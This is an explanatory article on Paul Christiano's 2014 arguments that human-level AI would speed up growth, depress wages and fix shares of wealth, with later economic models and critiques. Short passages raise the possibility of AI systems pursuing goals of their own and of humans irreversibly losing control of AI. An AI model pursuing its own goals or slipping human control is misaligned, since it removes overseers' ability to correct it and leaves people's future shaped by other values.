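# Paul Christiano's 2014 arguments on machine intelligence, wealth and control of the future

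## What Christiano wrote in 2014 and the ideas it rests on

Paul Christiano is an American computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. In 2014, as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, he wrote several short blog posts about how human-level AI, or "machine intelligence", would affect the economy and the long-run future. He used the term to mean AI that can do everything a human worker can do, as well as a human. He argued that the distribution of wealth and influence shortly after such AI arrives might last for a very long time. He also predicted much faster economic growth and very low human wages. With less confidence, he predicted that human values would no longer be the only values shaping the future.

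### The blog and its author

The posts appeared on *Rational Altruist*, a blog with the tagline "Adventures of a would-be do-gooder". Most of what Christiano wrote there is about how someone who wants to do as much good as possible should use their money and time. He discussed whether to give now or save and give later, whether altruists should fund technology that markets already reward, and whether to try to change society's moral values. He also proposed a market in "certificates of impact", which would let people buy and sell the credit for good deeds. His forecasts about wages and capital are relevant to these questions because an altruist who cares about the distant future has to know which features of the present will still matter by then.

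Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and then evaluated advanced AI models for the US government. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI.

Christiano published *We can probably influence the far future* on 4 May 2014, *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* on 14 May and *Three impacts of machine intelligence* on 23 August. Other sites have since republished the posts, with small differences. One copy of the August post is dated 23 August 2013, which must be a mistake, because it mentions *Humans Need Not Apply*, a video about automation that came out in August 2014.

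### Can anyone today affect the far future?

Both posts from May concern whether a person alive now can have a lasting and predictable effect on the very far future. Almost any action will change the far future somehow, but it is hard to predict in which direction, and hard to find a change that does not fade.

Christiano had set out the problem in October 2013 in *Influencing the Far Future*, written for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. He wrote that most changes "wash out" long before millions of years have passed. Some features of society drift towards the same outcome whatever anyone does, and others keep varying until the effect of any one intervention disappears. A change can last only where several outcomes are stable, so that an intervention at the right moment decides which one the world settles into.

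Christiano listed four kinds of change that might have a lasting effect on the far future. Extinction is the clearest, because life might never recover from it. A civilisation's values could also persist if it had the technology to ensure its successors shared them. Speeding up history has a permanent effect of a sort, but it only makes the same events happen earlier, which he considered close to morally neutral. The fourth kind was effects nobody had thought of yet, such as a norm that becomes entrenched. Most other choices could affect the far future only through one of these. He thought the design of the US government in the 18th century probably had no direct effect on the far future, but it affects the risk of a war that could destroy all life on Earth.

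Later writers have tried to define this kind of effect more precisely. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives three conditions. The effect could easily not have happened, its expected duration is a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifespan, and knowing about it should change one's estimate of how valuable the distant future will be. The kind of speedup Christiano described would fail, or nearly fail, the third condition.

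The post of 4 May contains an argument that gets round the need to name any such effect in advance. It runs roughly as follows:

1. There is a good chance that people with our aims will at some point get an opportunity to influence the long-run future in a predictable way.
2. Resources and abilities built up now, for instance by investing money, will help them use that opportunity when it comes.
3. So building up those resources now has a predictable long-term effect, although an indirect one.

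The argument favours flexible influence, meaning resources or power whose holder can decide later how to use them, so nobody has to know today what the opportunity will be. Suppose a donor's savings earn 5% a year for fifty years while the world economy grows by 3%. The donor ends up with about 2.6 times their original share of world wealth, which they can use for such an opportunity if one arises or for ordinary good works otherwise. Waiting also appealed to Christiano because he expected altruists to learn a great deal. In March 2014 he told Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Conversation with Paul Christiano on Cause Prioritization Research*, that he would not be surprised if the best philanthropy eventually became ten or a hundred times as effective as philanthropy was then.

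The reasoning is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the first step, which Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, later disputed in *Future Influence Is Hard*. Hanson argued that someone a thousand years ago who knew that an industrial revolution was likely within a few millennia could have done little beyond slightly improving the prospects of their family or perhaps their nation. Most of what they could do would have affected only the next few decades. In his view, either individuals have always had great influence over the far future, which he doubted, or the present is highly unusual, and anyone who believes the present is unusual needs to give a concrete argument for why.

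In his post of 14 May, Christiano attempted what Hanson would later demand. He too started from the world of a thousand years ago, and agreed that the distribution of wealth then has had little predictable effect on the world now. He thought human-level AI could end this pattern, because ownership of the machines might carry forward from one period to the next in a way that influence over people never has. If so, as Christiano noted, the years around the arrival of human-level AI would be the sort of opportunity that the earlier post had assumed. He called the idea plausible but "very far from certain".

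There is some tension between the two posts, though. If heirs, taxes and changing values wear away every fortune before human-level AI arrives, they will also wear away the savings of an altruist who is waiting for it. The problem is more serious the longer the wait. A fund can fairly easily serve its founder's purpose for thirty years, but is much less likely to do so for three hundred.

In the blog version of his August post, Christiano gave human-level AI "more than a 1-in-5 chance" of arriving within his lifetime. In the version he published on Medium, the figure is more than 1 in 4. He was a graduate student at the time, so "my lifetime" covers roughly fifty or sixty years. He did not show how he reached either figure. Neither makes human-level AI the most likely outcome over that period, but both are high enough that an altruist ought to prepare for it.

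### The three impacts and how he graded them

The August post lists three effects of human-level AI that Christiano considered much more important than any others. He expected growth rates to rise at least tenfold, so that four years might one day bring more change than the previous two hundred. Human wages would fall, probably very far, and most people would not work. Human values would no longer be the only goals that shape the future, because machines that make decisions might pursue goals of their own. He was more confident in some of these predictions than in others, and he thought some of the effects were better than others.

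| Impact | Likelihood | Effect on human welfare | Chance that coordination prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much faster growth | Relatively likely | Significant and positive | Low |
| Very low human wages | Relatively likely; the most robust of the three | Significant and positive | Low |
| A future shaped partly by other values | More speculative | Probably negative | Higher than for the other two |

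Coordination here means laws, agreements among researchers, or any other way people jointly refrain from something each has reason to do. Christiano doubted that it could stop the first two impacts, because holding back growth or automation would require living people to give up a great deal. He considered environmental problems an easier test of coordination, since the harms are clearer and acting requires less sacrifice. He thought regulation had a better chance of keeping machines with unwanted goals from gaining influence, because that would also require much less sacrifice than holding back growth or automation.

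Christiano's wage forecast describes a world in which AI can do everything people do, and he said explicitly that it was not a prediction about the near future. "Positive" in the table does not mean that everyone gains, because a fall in wages improves human lives only if people have some other income. In his optimistic scenario, they have it mainly because they own some of the machines. Someone who owns nothing would depend on the generosity of others or of the state.

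He considered the third impact the most important for the long run, although he was least sure of it. That combination matters for a blog about where to direct one's efforts, because an altruist's time is better spent on a bad outcome that people can still prevent. His later statements suggest that the worry grew more definite. In an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. If alignment failed as badly as possible, he thought, the loss would be close to total. By September 2026 he was warning of a real risk that people could irreversibly lose control of AI in the near future, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). These later warnings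 are broader than his August 2014 forecast, because they cover sudden catastrophe as well as the slow shift he had in mind then.

In 2014 Christiano expected all three changes to come gradually. Growth had been speeding up for most of history. He thought wages would start to fall, unevenly, long before everybody became unemployable. Firms could already make decisions that no individual in them would have made, and more automation would extend this little by little. If the changes are gradual, early signs should appear well before human-level AI arrives, and people would have some time to respond.

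Christiano claimed little originality for these ideas. He wrote that the growth and wage predictions feature prominently in Hanson's work on an economy of human emulations, which are software copies of human minds that can do a person's job. Many of his other points came from Carl Shulman, a researcher who also writes about the long-run effects of AI. Most of the ideas were older still. As early as 1821, David Ricardo discussed what happens to wages when machines directly replace workers. Christiano wanted to collect the ideas in one place and separate them, so that a reader could accept some and reject others.

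In the May post on capital, Christiano said he was trying to work out what is likely to happen and was making no claim about what ought to happen. The disclaimer matters because the post suggests that the owners of capital may keep their share of the world more or less forever, which a careless reader might take for a defence of them. He did not keep to it entirely. He described a world where machines have driven wages below subsistence as "desirable if properly managed", and he ended by cautioning against too relaxed an attitude to machines owning much of the future. But the argument about wealth does not depend on either remark, so it can be assessed as a forecast.

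### Capital, income shares and control

Both posts rest on some basic economics. Capital is everything productive that someone can own, including machines, land, software and, in these arguments, AI systems. Part of an economy's income goes to workers as wages, and the rest goes to the owners of capital as profit, rent and interest. The fraction that goes to workers is called the labour share, and the fraction that goes to owners is called the capital share.

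In an economy of 100 workers that produces 100 units of income a year, a labour share of 70% gives each worker 0.7 units and the owners of capital 30 in total. Someone who owns 1% of the capital gets 0.3 units, less than half of one worker's wage. Christiano used the same proportions in May, with 1% of the world's capital bringing in about 0.3% of the world's income. If AI raises production to 1,000 units while the labour share falls to 10%, each worker earns 1 unit, which is more than before, and the owner of 1% of the capital receives 9. If the labour share then falls to 5%, each worker earns 0.5 units and is worse off than at the start.

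The labour share can fall without wages falling if the economy grows fast enough. The August forecast is about the level of wages, while the May argument depends on how income is divided between labour and capital. As the labour share approaches zero, someone with 1% of the capital would receive nearly 1% of all income, whereas today they get less than a third of that. AI systems would still do work in such an economy, but their earnings would go to their owners, so they count here as capital income.

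Christiano's other basic idea, which is less standard, was to ask which values control the world's resources, rather than which people do. He suggested thinking of people, organisations and other agents as "soups of potentially conflicting values", and said that a value controls a resource when the resource is used to serve that value, whoever owns it. He used "values" very broadly, to include both moral theories such as utilitarianism and a single person's self-interest (his example was Barack Obama's). He expected idealistic values to control only a fairly small share of the world's resources.

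Suppose a rich woman spends most of her fortune on her family's comfort, some on a cathedral and a little on malaria nets. She controls all of the money in the ordinary sense, but in Christiano's sense at least three values control it, in unequal parts. If her son inherits everything and sells the cathedral's endowment to buy racehorses, the family is as rich as before, but resources that served one of those values now serve another. Conversely, a foundation whose managers follow the founder's wishes keeps resources in the service of the founder's values long after the founder has died.

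This way of speaking lets Christiano treat a family, a company and an AI system alike, without first deciding whether a machine can own property or counts as a person. It also makes his claims harder to check. A factory may serve its shareholders' wish for profit, its managers' ambition and its customers' taste for cheap furniture, and he gave no rule for dividing it among them. Tax records and wealth surveys list owners but don't show what they use their wealth for, and two people with equal fortunes may use them for entirely different ends. In a country where the same families stay rich for centuries, the values its wealth serves could still change completely.

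## Why he expected AI to speed up growth and lower wages

The world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, which doubles it about every 23 years. Christiano expected human-level AI to make growth at least ten times as fast. At 30% a year, the economy would double in under three years. He described two ways AI could speed up growth this much and pointed to a historical pattern that made such growth seem less outlandish.

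### Automated research

Suppose a year of human research halves the cost of the hardware and software that do some job. Once AI systems can do the research, a year of their effort should halve the cost again. But AI now costs half as much, so the same budget buys twice the effort, and the next halving takes only six months. The one after that takes three months, then six weeks, and so on. These times add up to 12 months, so progress becomes infinitely fast by the end of the year.

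Christiano did not believe this literally. Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and making it cheaper doesn't always make it faster, because a thousand researchers can't finish a month-long experiment in an hour. He guessed that these limits would matter only far beyond human level, after a period of very fast progress, but he left the argument for this to another post.

The conclusion that progress accelerates depends on his guess. Suppose each halving needs k times as much research effort as the one before. Each halving also doubles the effort that a given budget buys, so each takes k/2 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if k is below 2. In the story above, k is 1. If k is 1.5, a six-month halving is followed by one of four and a half months, and progress still becomes infinitely fast after two years. If k is 2, every halving takes six months and progress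 never speeds up. If k is 3, the halvings take six months, then nine, then more than thirteen.

For the US economy, k seems to be far above 2. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate that implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25%, so doubling productivity would take nearly nine times the effort. k could be much lower for AI hardware and software, since those fields have improved unusually quickly, but the economy-wide estimate gives little support to the idea that progress from automated research would keep accelerating by itself.

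Erdil and Besiroglu still find that growth would accelerate, because their model lets the economy reinvest its output in machines as well as research. Output in the model is AK^β, where A is productivity, K is the stock of machines (AI workers included) and β measures how strongly output responds to more machines. Growth keeps speeding up if β is above 0.68, which means that doubling the machines must raise output by at least 60%. If machines can do all the work, doubling them should come close to doubling output. The economists Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed models of this kind, also conclude that automating production would greatly speed up growth even without automated research, while automating research alone might not.

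### Machines that build machines

Christiano's other mechanism would speed up growth even if technology stopped improving. Companies today can build more factories but not more workers, so each extra factory adds less output than the last. If machines did all the work, including building more machines, the economy could grow as fast as machines can increase in number, which is much faster than people do. Christiano expected this growth to continue until resources ran short.

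Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much a society would have to invest for AI to raise growth above 30% a year. In their model, growth exceeds that rate if c is below $150,000 × s^(10/7), where c is the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work and s is the share of its income that society invests. They put c at about $15,000, based on hardware prices of the time and a rough estimate of how much computing the human brain does. Society would then have to invest about 20% of its income, as many Western countries have done in the past. The brain estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and if each AI system cost $150,000, society would have to invest all of its income.

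The calculation also assumes that machines can take over every task. If a few essential tasks can't be automated, they limit the growth of the whole economy, however cheap everything else becomes. Shortages of land or energy could also limit growth, and governments might restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine such objections and found none of them decisive. They thought widespread automation was about as likely as not to lead to growth of 30% a year by the end of the century.

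### The historical record

In the estimates Christiano used, the world economy's doubling time fell from more than 1,500 years about 10,000 years ago to around 150 years by the 17th century and around 15 in the 20th. Extending the pre-1950 trend gives an infinitely large economy sometime in the 21st century. Christiano did not treat this as a forecast and concluded only that much faster growth should not surprise anyone. He acknowledged that the previous 50 years had departed from the trend. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which draws on the same data, finds that growth has lagged "very significantly" behind the trend.

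The older growth data are weaker than he assumed. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, checked the sources and found "very little empirical support" for a long, steady acceleration. One widely used set of figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel thought a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fitted the data at least as well.

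Replying in the comments, Christiano accepted that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to show much. He still favoured continuous acceleration because it is the simpler model and fits the more reliable data after 1500. David Roodman, who had modelled the whole record in a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, mostly sided with Christiano in the same discussion, but granted that growth may have sped up in bursts. When Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of output being as high as it was in 1820.

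Even if past growth came in bursts, it could accelerate again. Robin Hanson, who had described history as a series of distinct growth modes, thought a new and much faster one could well begin within a century. But if growth has jumped only once or twice, history offers little evidence about when the next jump will come or whether AI will cause it. The case for faster growth therefore depends mainly on whether machines can replace workers.

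### The objection from interest rates

A commenter on a copy of the August post agreed with the economic forecasts but could not reconcile them with the low interest rates on 30-year US government bonds. People who expect to be far richer in thirty years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should raise interest rates.

Christiano answered that investors thought an AI boom unlikely. He did not think they were well placed to judge, because they get almost no feedback on 30-year forecasts and betting on one ties up money for decades. He had himself bet against 30-year US debt, as a very small part of the investments he had made with an AI boom in mind. The reader objected that most of the value of shares also comes from the distant future, so investors who can't price a 30-year bond can't price shares either. Christiano partly agreed. He thought markets were good at valuing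 companies relative to one another, but worse at setting the overall level of share prices.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) developed the objection into a full argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They pointed out that fear of extinction should raise interest rates, as expecting a boom would, because people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters in 89 countries, they found that higher growth expectations go with higher long-term rates. In an earlier post, they had concluded that either advanced AI was decades away or investors were badly underestimating it.

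Later evidence complicates that choice. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly when a release led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. In the standard model, the fall means that investors came to expect less growth or worry less about extreme outcomes, and either would be an odd response to news of faster AI progress.

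One possible explanation is that the gains from AI go mostly to people who own shares, while people who buy safe bonds expect to lose out, so they save more. Caleb Maresca built a model of this in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Andrews and Farboodi could not tell which explanation is right. But if Maresca's is even partly right, low interest rates are much weaker evidence against Christiano than the commenter supposed.

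### Growth so far and scenarios for 2030

Productivity figures show little sign of a boom. According to The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, productivity growth is only slightly above its longer-term trend, and the excitement about it is based more on expectations than on hard data.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out what different rates of AI progress would mean for the US economy by 2030. In its "modest" scenario, AI raises GDP by 1.6%. In its "extreme" scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year, still short of Christiano's tenfold increase. In every scenario, automated research raises labour productivity by well under 1%, because research still depends on physical tasks. But the model leaves out advances in robotics and some of the ways AI research could speed itself up, both of which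 Christiano's argument relies on. The paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, and experts disagree widely about how likely such outcomes are. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that they disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

### Why wages might fall

Christiano considered the fall in wages the most robust of his three predictions. Once human-level AI exists, no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same job. If an AI accountant costs $5,000 a year to run, a human accountant can't expect to earn much more than that, and the limit falls as hardware gets cheaper.

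Automation has not made people unemployable so far, but Christiano took this as evidence only about the near future. He thought machines would first make workers more productive and later replace them, just as better carriages made horses more useful before engines replaced them. Along the way, he expected wages to fall for many kinds of workers and rise for those still needed alongside machines, a group that would shrink until nobody was left. In a scenario from Korinek and Suh, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes, full automation takes 20 years, and wages grow slightly at first but collapse before it is complete.

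As capital per worker grows, labour's share of income falls if capital and labour are gross substitutes and rises if they are gross complements. Suppose capital earns 30% of income and capital per worker doubles. Each unit of capital will then earn less relative to wages. If it earns a quarter less, total capital income still rises relative to wages, and capital's share goes up to 39%, as happens with substitutes. If it earns two thirds less, capital's share falls to 22%, as happens with complements. Most estimates suggest that capital and labour are complements in today's economy. Christiano's forecast requires them to become substitutes, which seems likely if machines can do any job.

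### A taste for human-made goods

People may still want some things because a human provides them, such as a concert with live performers. Christiano allowed for this but thought it would be a small part of the economy. The economist Philip Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that it need not be small, even if people care about such things only a little. He measures a person's wellbeing as

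u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human-made ones. However much people consume, machine-made goods can never add more than 10 to their wellbeing and human-made goods can never add more than 1. Nobody needs human-made goods to live well.

In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the wellbeing one more unit brings, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human-made ones. Multiplying each by its quantity gives the amount people spend on that type of good. The table keeps L at 1, because the number of workers per person can't grow much, and lets machine-made goods become more plentiful.

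| Machine-made goods (K) | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human-made goods | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Once people have plenty of machine-made goods, doubling the quantity cuts the value of one more unit by more than half, so total spending on them falls. In the last row, human-made goods provide only about 6% of wellbeing but account for 99% of spending. Most models of automation leave out this possibility because they treat all goods as a single "output". If machines can produce output without workers, the labour share in those models falls to zero.

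Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero. One reason is that many other things will stay scarce, including land, natural beaches and patented products. People may also never tire of some things that machines provide. For example, a donor who wants to create as much happiness as possible can always use more capital, and armies and law firms need more whenever their opponents get more.

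Another reason is that a concert takes up an evening people could spend on whatever else machines can offer. If those alternatives become good enough, people might not go even if the ticket were free.

His main argument is about new products. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would have all the horses and yurts they wanted and would spend nearly everything on songs. Instead people invented cars and smartphones. People in a richer world with cleverer machines should keep inventing things they want more than another concert. A study by Hubmer found that richer people in the US do spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods. The labour share fell anyway, because new technology kept creating more uses for capital.

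The Mongolian example supports the theory less than it seems to, because people also made the cars and smartphones. A taste for songs did not come to dominate the economy, but nobody has yet seen an economy where being human is workers' only remaining advantage. Trammell admits that people still pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers. His case makes a very low labour share likely but does not come close to proving it.

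### Falling share, rising wages?

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks the labour share is much less likely to disappear entirely. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), he responds to an essay on inequality by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Albrecht argues that the share reaches zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital keeps growing forever relative to labour.

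For capital to keep growing, machines must earn enough to cover their loss of value and reward savers for waiting. AI hardware goes out of date quickly. If it loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, each new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many already exist. If returns drop below that, capital stops growing, and capital's share of income might settle at 60% or 70%.

A $15,000 machine that did an American employee's job would easily meet that threshold at first, but whether the billionth would meet it depends on how much land and energy remained. Albrecht's other case, which he treats as extreme, is close to what Christiano assumed from the start. If AI can do everything a worker can, people have an advantage only where customers care that a human did the work.

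Even if labour's share of income vanishes, wages may not fall. Suppose a machine can cook 100 meals or give 10 music lessons in an hour, while a person can cook two meals or give one lesson. The machine is better at both, but each lesson it gives means ten fewer meals. Its owner gains by trading a person fewer than ten meals for a lesson, and the person gains by getting more than two. This is comparative advantage, and on that basis Trammell says that wages rise after full automation in the most straightforward models.

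However, the gain is not guaranteed. If owners can cheaply build another machine to give lessons, they won't pay ten meals for a lesson. If machines also push up the price of land and energy, a person may be unable to afford the ingredients for even two meals. Horses could still pull carts after engines arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how much natural resources matter. Christiano's prediction that wages would fall is therefore less well supported than a prediction that labour's share of income would fall.

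So far there is little evidence that AI has sped up growth or lowered wages. Korinek and colleagues describe its effects on the US labour market up to September 2026 as "relatively muted", although AI use has grown rapidly. Labour still receives about 60% of income, and studies disagree about whether starting wages have fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. The effects may stay small, or they may have barely begun. In the extreme scenario for 2030, labour's share of income drops to 45% and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Compared with what they would have been without AI, wages are 11.5% lower for cognitive work and 34% higher in other jobs, such as construction. Christiano described a similarly uneven transition, in which pay rises for people whose work is still needed alongside machines and falls for the rest.

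## How AI could fix the distribution of wealth and influence

If machines take over nearly all work, almost everything that produces income will be something a person can own. Christiano considered what would happen to ownership after that. He began with a simple model of how resources accumulate, which he called naïve and "empirically untenable". He then asked why the world doesn't fit the model today, and whether it would once human-level AI exists.

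### The simple accumulation model

In the model, whoever controls resources today also controls what those resources produce. Some owners' values lead them to invest everything for the future, while others prefer to spend. Spent resources produce nothing more, so the spenders' share shrinks until patient owners control almost everything. From then on, shares stay the same as long as the owners stay patient.

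Suppose patient investors start with 10% of the world's wealth and reinvest their whole return of 5% a year, while everyone else spends half of theirs. The patient group would own half of all wealth after about 90 years and 90% of it after about 180.

In such a world, someone who received 1% of all resources and invested them patiently could keep that share for a very long time. But the model describes a world very different from ours, in which people save nearly all their income and long-term investors already dominate the economy.

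### Why fortunes fade today

Christiano thought most of the mismatch arose because people are the most important resource in the world and nobody can control the next generation. He gave four reasons why influence fades and argued that AI could reverse each of them.

Children do not reliably take on their parents' values. If 1% of people hold some set of values today, a different fraction may hold them a generation later, and individuals also change their minds. But if owners of AI systems learn to set the systems' values directly, those systems could share their owners' values and build successors that share them too.

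Most income goes to workers, so someone who owns 1% of the world's capital tends to see that share shrink as the economy grows. If AI systems do all the work, the same person also owns about 1% of the workers.

Governments tax large fortunes and sometimes seize them. Christiano answered that AI systems might gain political representation, and that an owner would then have no particular reason to fear redistribution if 1% of those systems shared the owner's values. This is the least convincing of the four reversals, because it depends on AI systems having a say in politics. If only humans vote, and most of them have lost their wages, they will have more reason than before to tax the owners.

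Finally, owners die and must leave their wealth to heirs or managers whose values differ at least slightly from their own. An AI manager could share its owner's values exactly. Once technology stopped changing much, the same manager or copies of it could serve indefinitely.

Christiano saw each generation's weak control over the next as a quirk of biology. Evolution produced human beings, who barely understand how they themselves work. He expected people to be much better at understanding and controlling the technologies they design. If so, the arrival of AI could lead to what he called a "crystallization of influence", in which shares of influence become fixed for a very long time.

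He also considered the objection that owners never capture everything their property produces, because some of it is lost to accidents or ends up with other people. If accidents destroy 1% of everything each year in a world that would otherwise grow by 2%, they reduce growth to 1% but leave everyone's share unchanged. If other people pick up what an owner loses, then looking for such windfalls is profitable, and AI systems could do it too. Someone with 1% of all capital could own 1% of those systems and get back, on average, as much as they lose.

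That answer works for an owner with diversified investments, but someone whose whole fortune is in one company can still lose it, even if gains and losses balance across the economy.

### How a 1% share changes over time

The share of new capital that an owner of capital can buy depends on how income is divided between capital and labour. A simple calculation, which is not in Christiano's post, shows this. Suppose a woman owns 1% of the world's capital and has no other source of income, everyone saves the same fraction of their income, and there are no taxes. If capital earns 30% of all income, she receives 0.3% of all income and so buys 0.3% of any new capital.

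When the capital stock doubles, half of it is old and half is new. She owns 1% of the old half and 0.3% of the new half, or 0.65% of the total. Each further doubling multiplies her share by 0.65 again. With other capital shares, the result is as follows:

| Capital's share of income | Her share after one doubling | Her share after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.65% | 0.013% |
| 70% | 0.85% | 0.20% |
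| 90% | 0.95% | 0.60% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

The table updates her income only once per doubling. With continuous updates, her share in the first row would fall slightly faster, to about 0.008%.

Her share stays constant only if labour receives nothing. Even if capital's share of income settled at 70%, as Albrecht thought possible, she would lose four fifths of her own share by the time capital had doubled ten times. Faster growth would bring that loss sooner, since ten doublings take about 230 years if capital grows by 3% a year but only 26 years if it grows by 30%. A boom in which workers still earned a large part of all income would therefore shrink the share held by old fortunes unusually quickly.

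She could prevent this by saving more than other people. With capital earning 30% of income, her savings rate would have to be 3.3 times that of the whole economy. If the economy saves 25% of its income, she would have to save 83% of hers. A few families might manage that for a while, but their descendants would have to keep it up for centuries.

### Piketty's theory in an automated economy

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel reached a related conclusion from the work of the French economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation because rich people save more than others and earn higher returns. He thought this would continue unless governments redistributed heavily or a shock, such as a war or a reckless heir, interrupted it.

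Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital and labour were gross complements and saving by the rich also raised wages, which limited inequality. They expect AI to make capital and labour gross substitutes, which would remove that limit.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If everyone faced the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and suffered no shocks after full automation, inequality would settle at a very high level, perhaps 0.95, and shares would stay fixed, as in Christiano's model.

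Trammell and Patel expect wealth to become even more concentrated than that, because people will continue to save different amounts and earn different returns. Large investors can spread the cost of research and advice over more money, and they can buy into private companies that small investors can't. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Founders who start with little sometimes overtake old fortunes today, but if AI systems start the companies, the gains go to whoever owns those systems.

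Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up with the wealth. Suppose an investor can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and each bet on heads either doubles the stake or loses it. If she stakes half her wealth every time, her average gain is 10% per bet. Yet if she wins 60 of 100 bets, the expected number, she ends up with about 3% of her original wealth. The high average comes from a few investors with extraordinary luck. If she stakes only 20% each time, her average gain is 4% per bet, but with the same 60 wins she ends up with 7.5 times her original wealth.

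Under the Kelly rule, investors maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which in this example means staking 20%. Investors who risk much more usually go broke, and those who risk much less fall behind. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, those who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly own nearly everything, given enough time. Christiano had also expected patient values to displace impatient ones. Trammell and Patel add that even among patient owners, those who start richest and handle risk best will pull ahead.

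The same applies to countries. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. Once production no longer depends on workers, each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help only a little, since natural resources account for about 5% of world income.

So far, capital ownership has become less concentrated. Milanovic and Ranaldi (2026) found that the Gini coefficient for global capital income fell from 0.97 to 0.94 this century, while the share of people receiving more than $100 a year from capital rose from 12% to 27%. China and Russia moved up the global ranking, and most Western countries moved down. This suggests that shares of capital are not yet fixed, which is consistent with Christiano's account of the present. But capital income is still extremely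 unequal. If all income came from capital and ownership stayed as it is, the Gini coefficient for total income would be close to Trammell and Patel's figure of 0.95.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global tax on capital, with much higher rates for the very rich, would be "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. They consider several alternatives. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would interfere less with saving, but capital would still end up in very few hands. Governments could tax the consumption of the rich more heavily, but the rich might wait to spend until a friendlier government lowered the rate. Taxes on land and minerals can't raise more than those resources earn.

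They also want to spread ownership because wealth brings political power. A small group that owned a robotic army could suppress a revolt without popular support. But they expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. This casts further doubt on Christiano's view that redistribution would stop eroding fortunes.

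The tax would have serious drawbacks. In an automated economy, growth depends on how much people save, so a tax that discourages saving slows growth permanently. Capital would also be easier to move. Suppose an investor with equal amounts in two countries responds to a tax increase in one by putting all her new investment in the other. She would have twice as much in the low-tax country in around a decade with a 5% return, but in less than a year with a 100% return.

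Robot factories would not need to be near skilled workers, and might operate in international waters or in space. Large countries can pressure tax havens today because the havens have small economies. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope AI might help governments monitor one another and keep their promises, but they call this hope tenuous.

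Albrecht objected in Economic Forces that such a tax would hurt workers during the transition. If savers require a certain after-tax return, they will invest less until the pre-tax return rises enough to provide it. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. The objection is strong while people still earn wages, but it matters little if wages become a negligible part of income. Trammell and Patel's proposal therefore makes more sense after full automation than before, though by then the richest owners may be powerful enough to block it.

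A much smaller tax might be enough if the aim were only to give everyone a good life. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to the essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that an automated economy would be so rich that a very low tax could support every living person in great comfort. Such a tax would barely change the distribution of wealth, so it would not prevent the outcome Christiano described.

### Would property rights survive?

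Everything so far assumes that owners can keep what they own. The technology writer Ben Thompson doubted this in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He found it odd to imagine that people would still control AI with such extraordinary abilities, and that 2025 property law would still govern it. He thought it more realistic that people would lose control of the AI. If they kept control and machines could provide everything anyone wanted, he expected ideas about property to change considerably.

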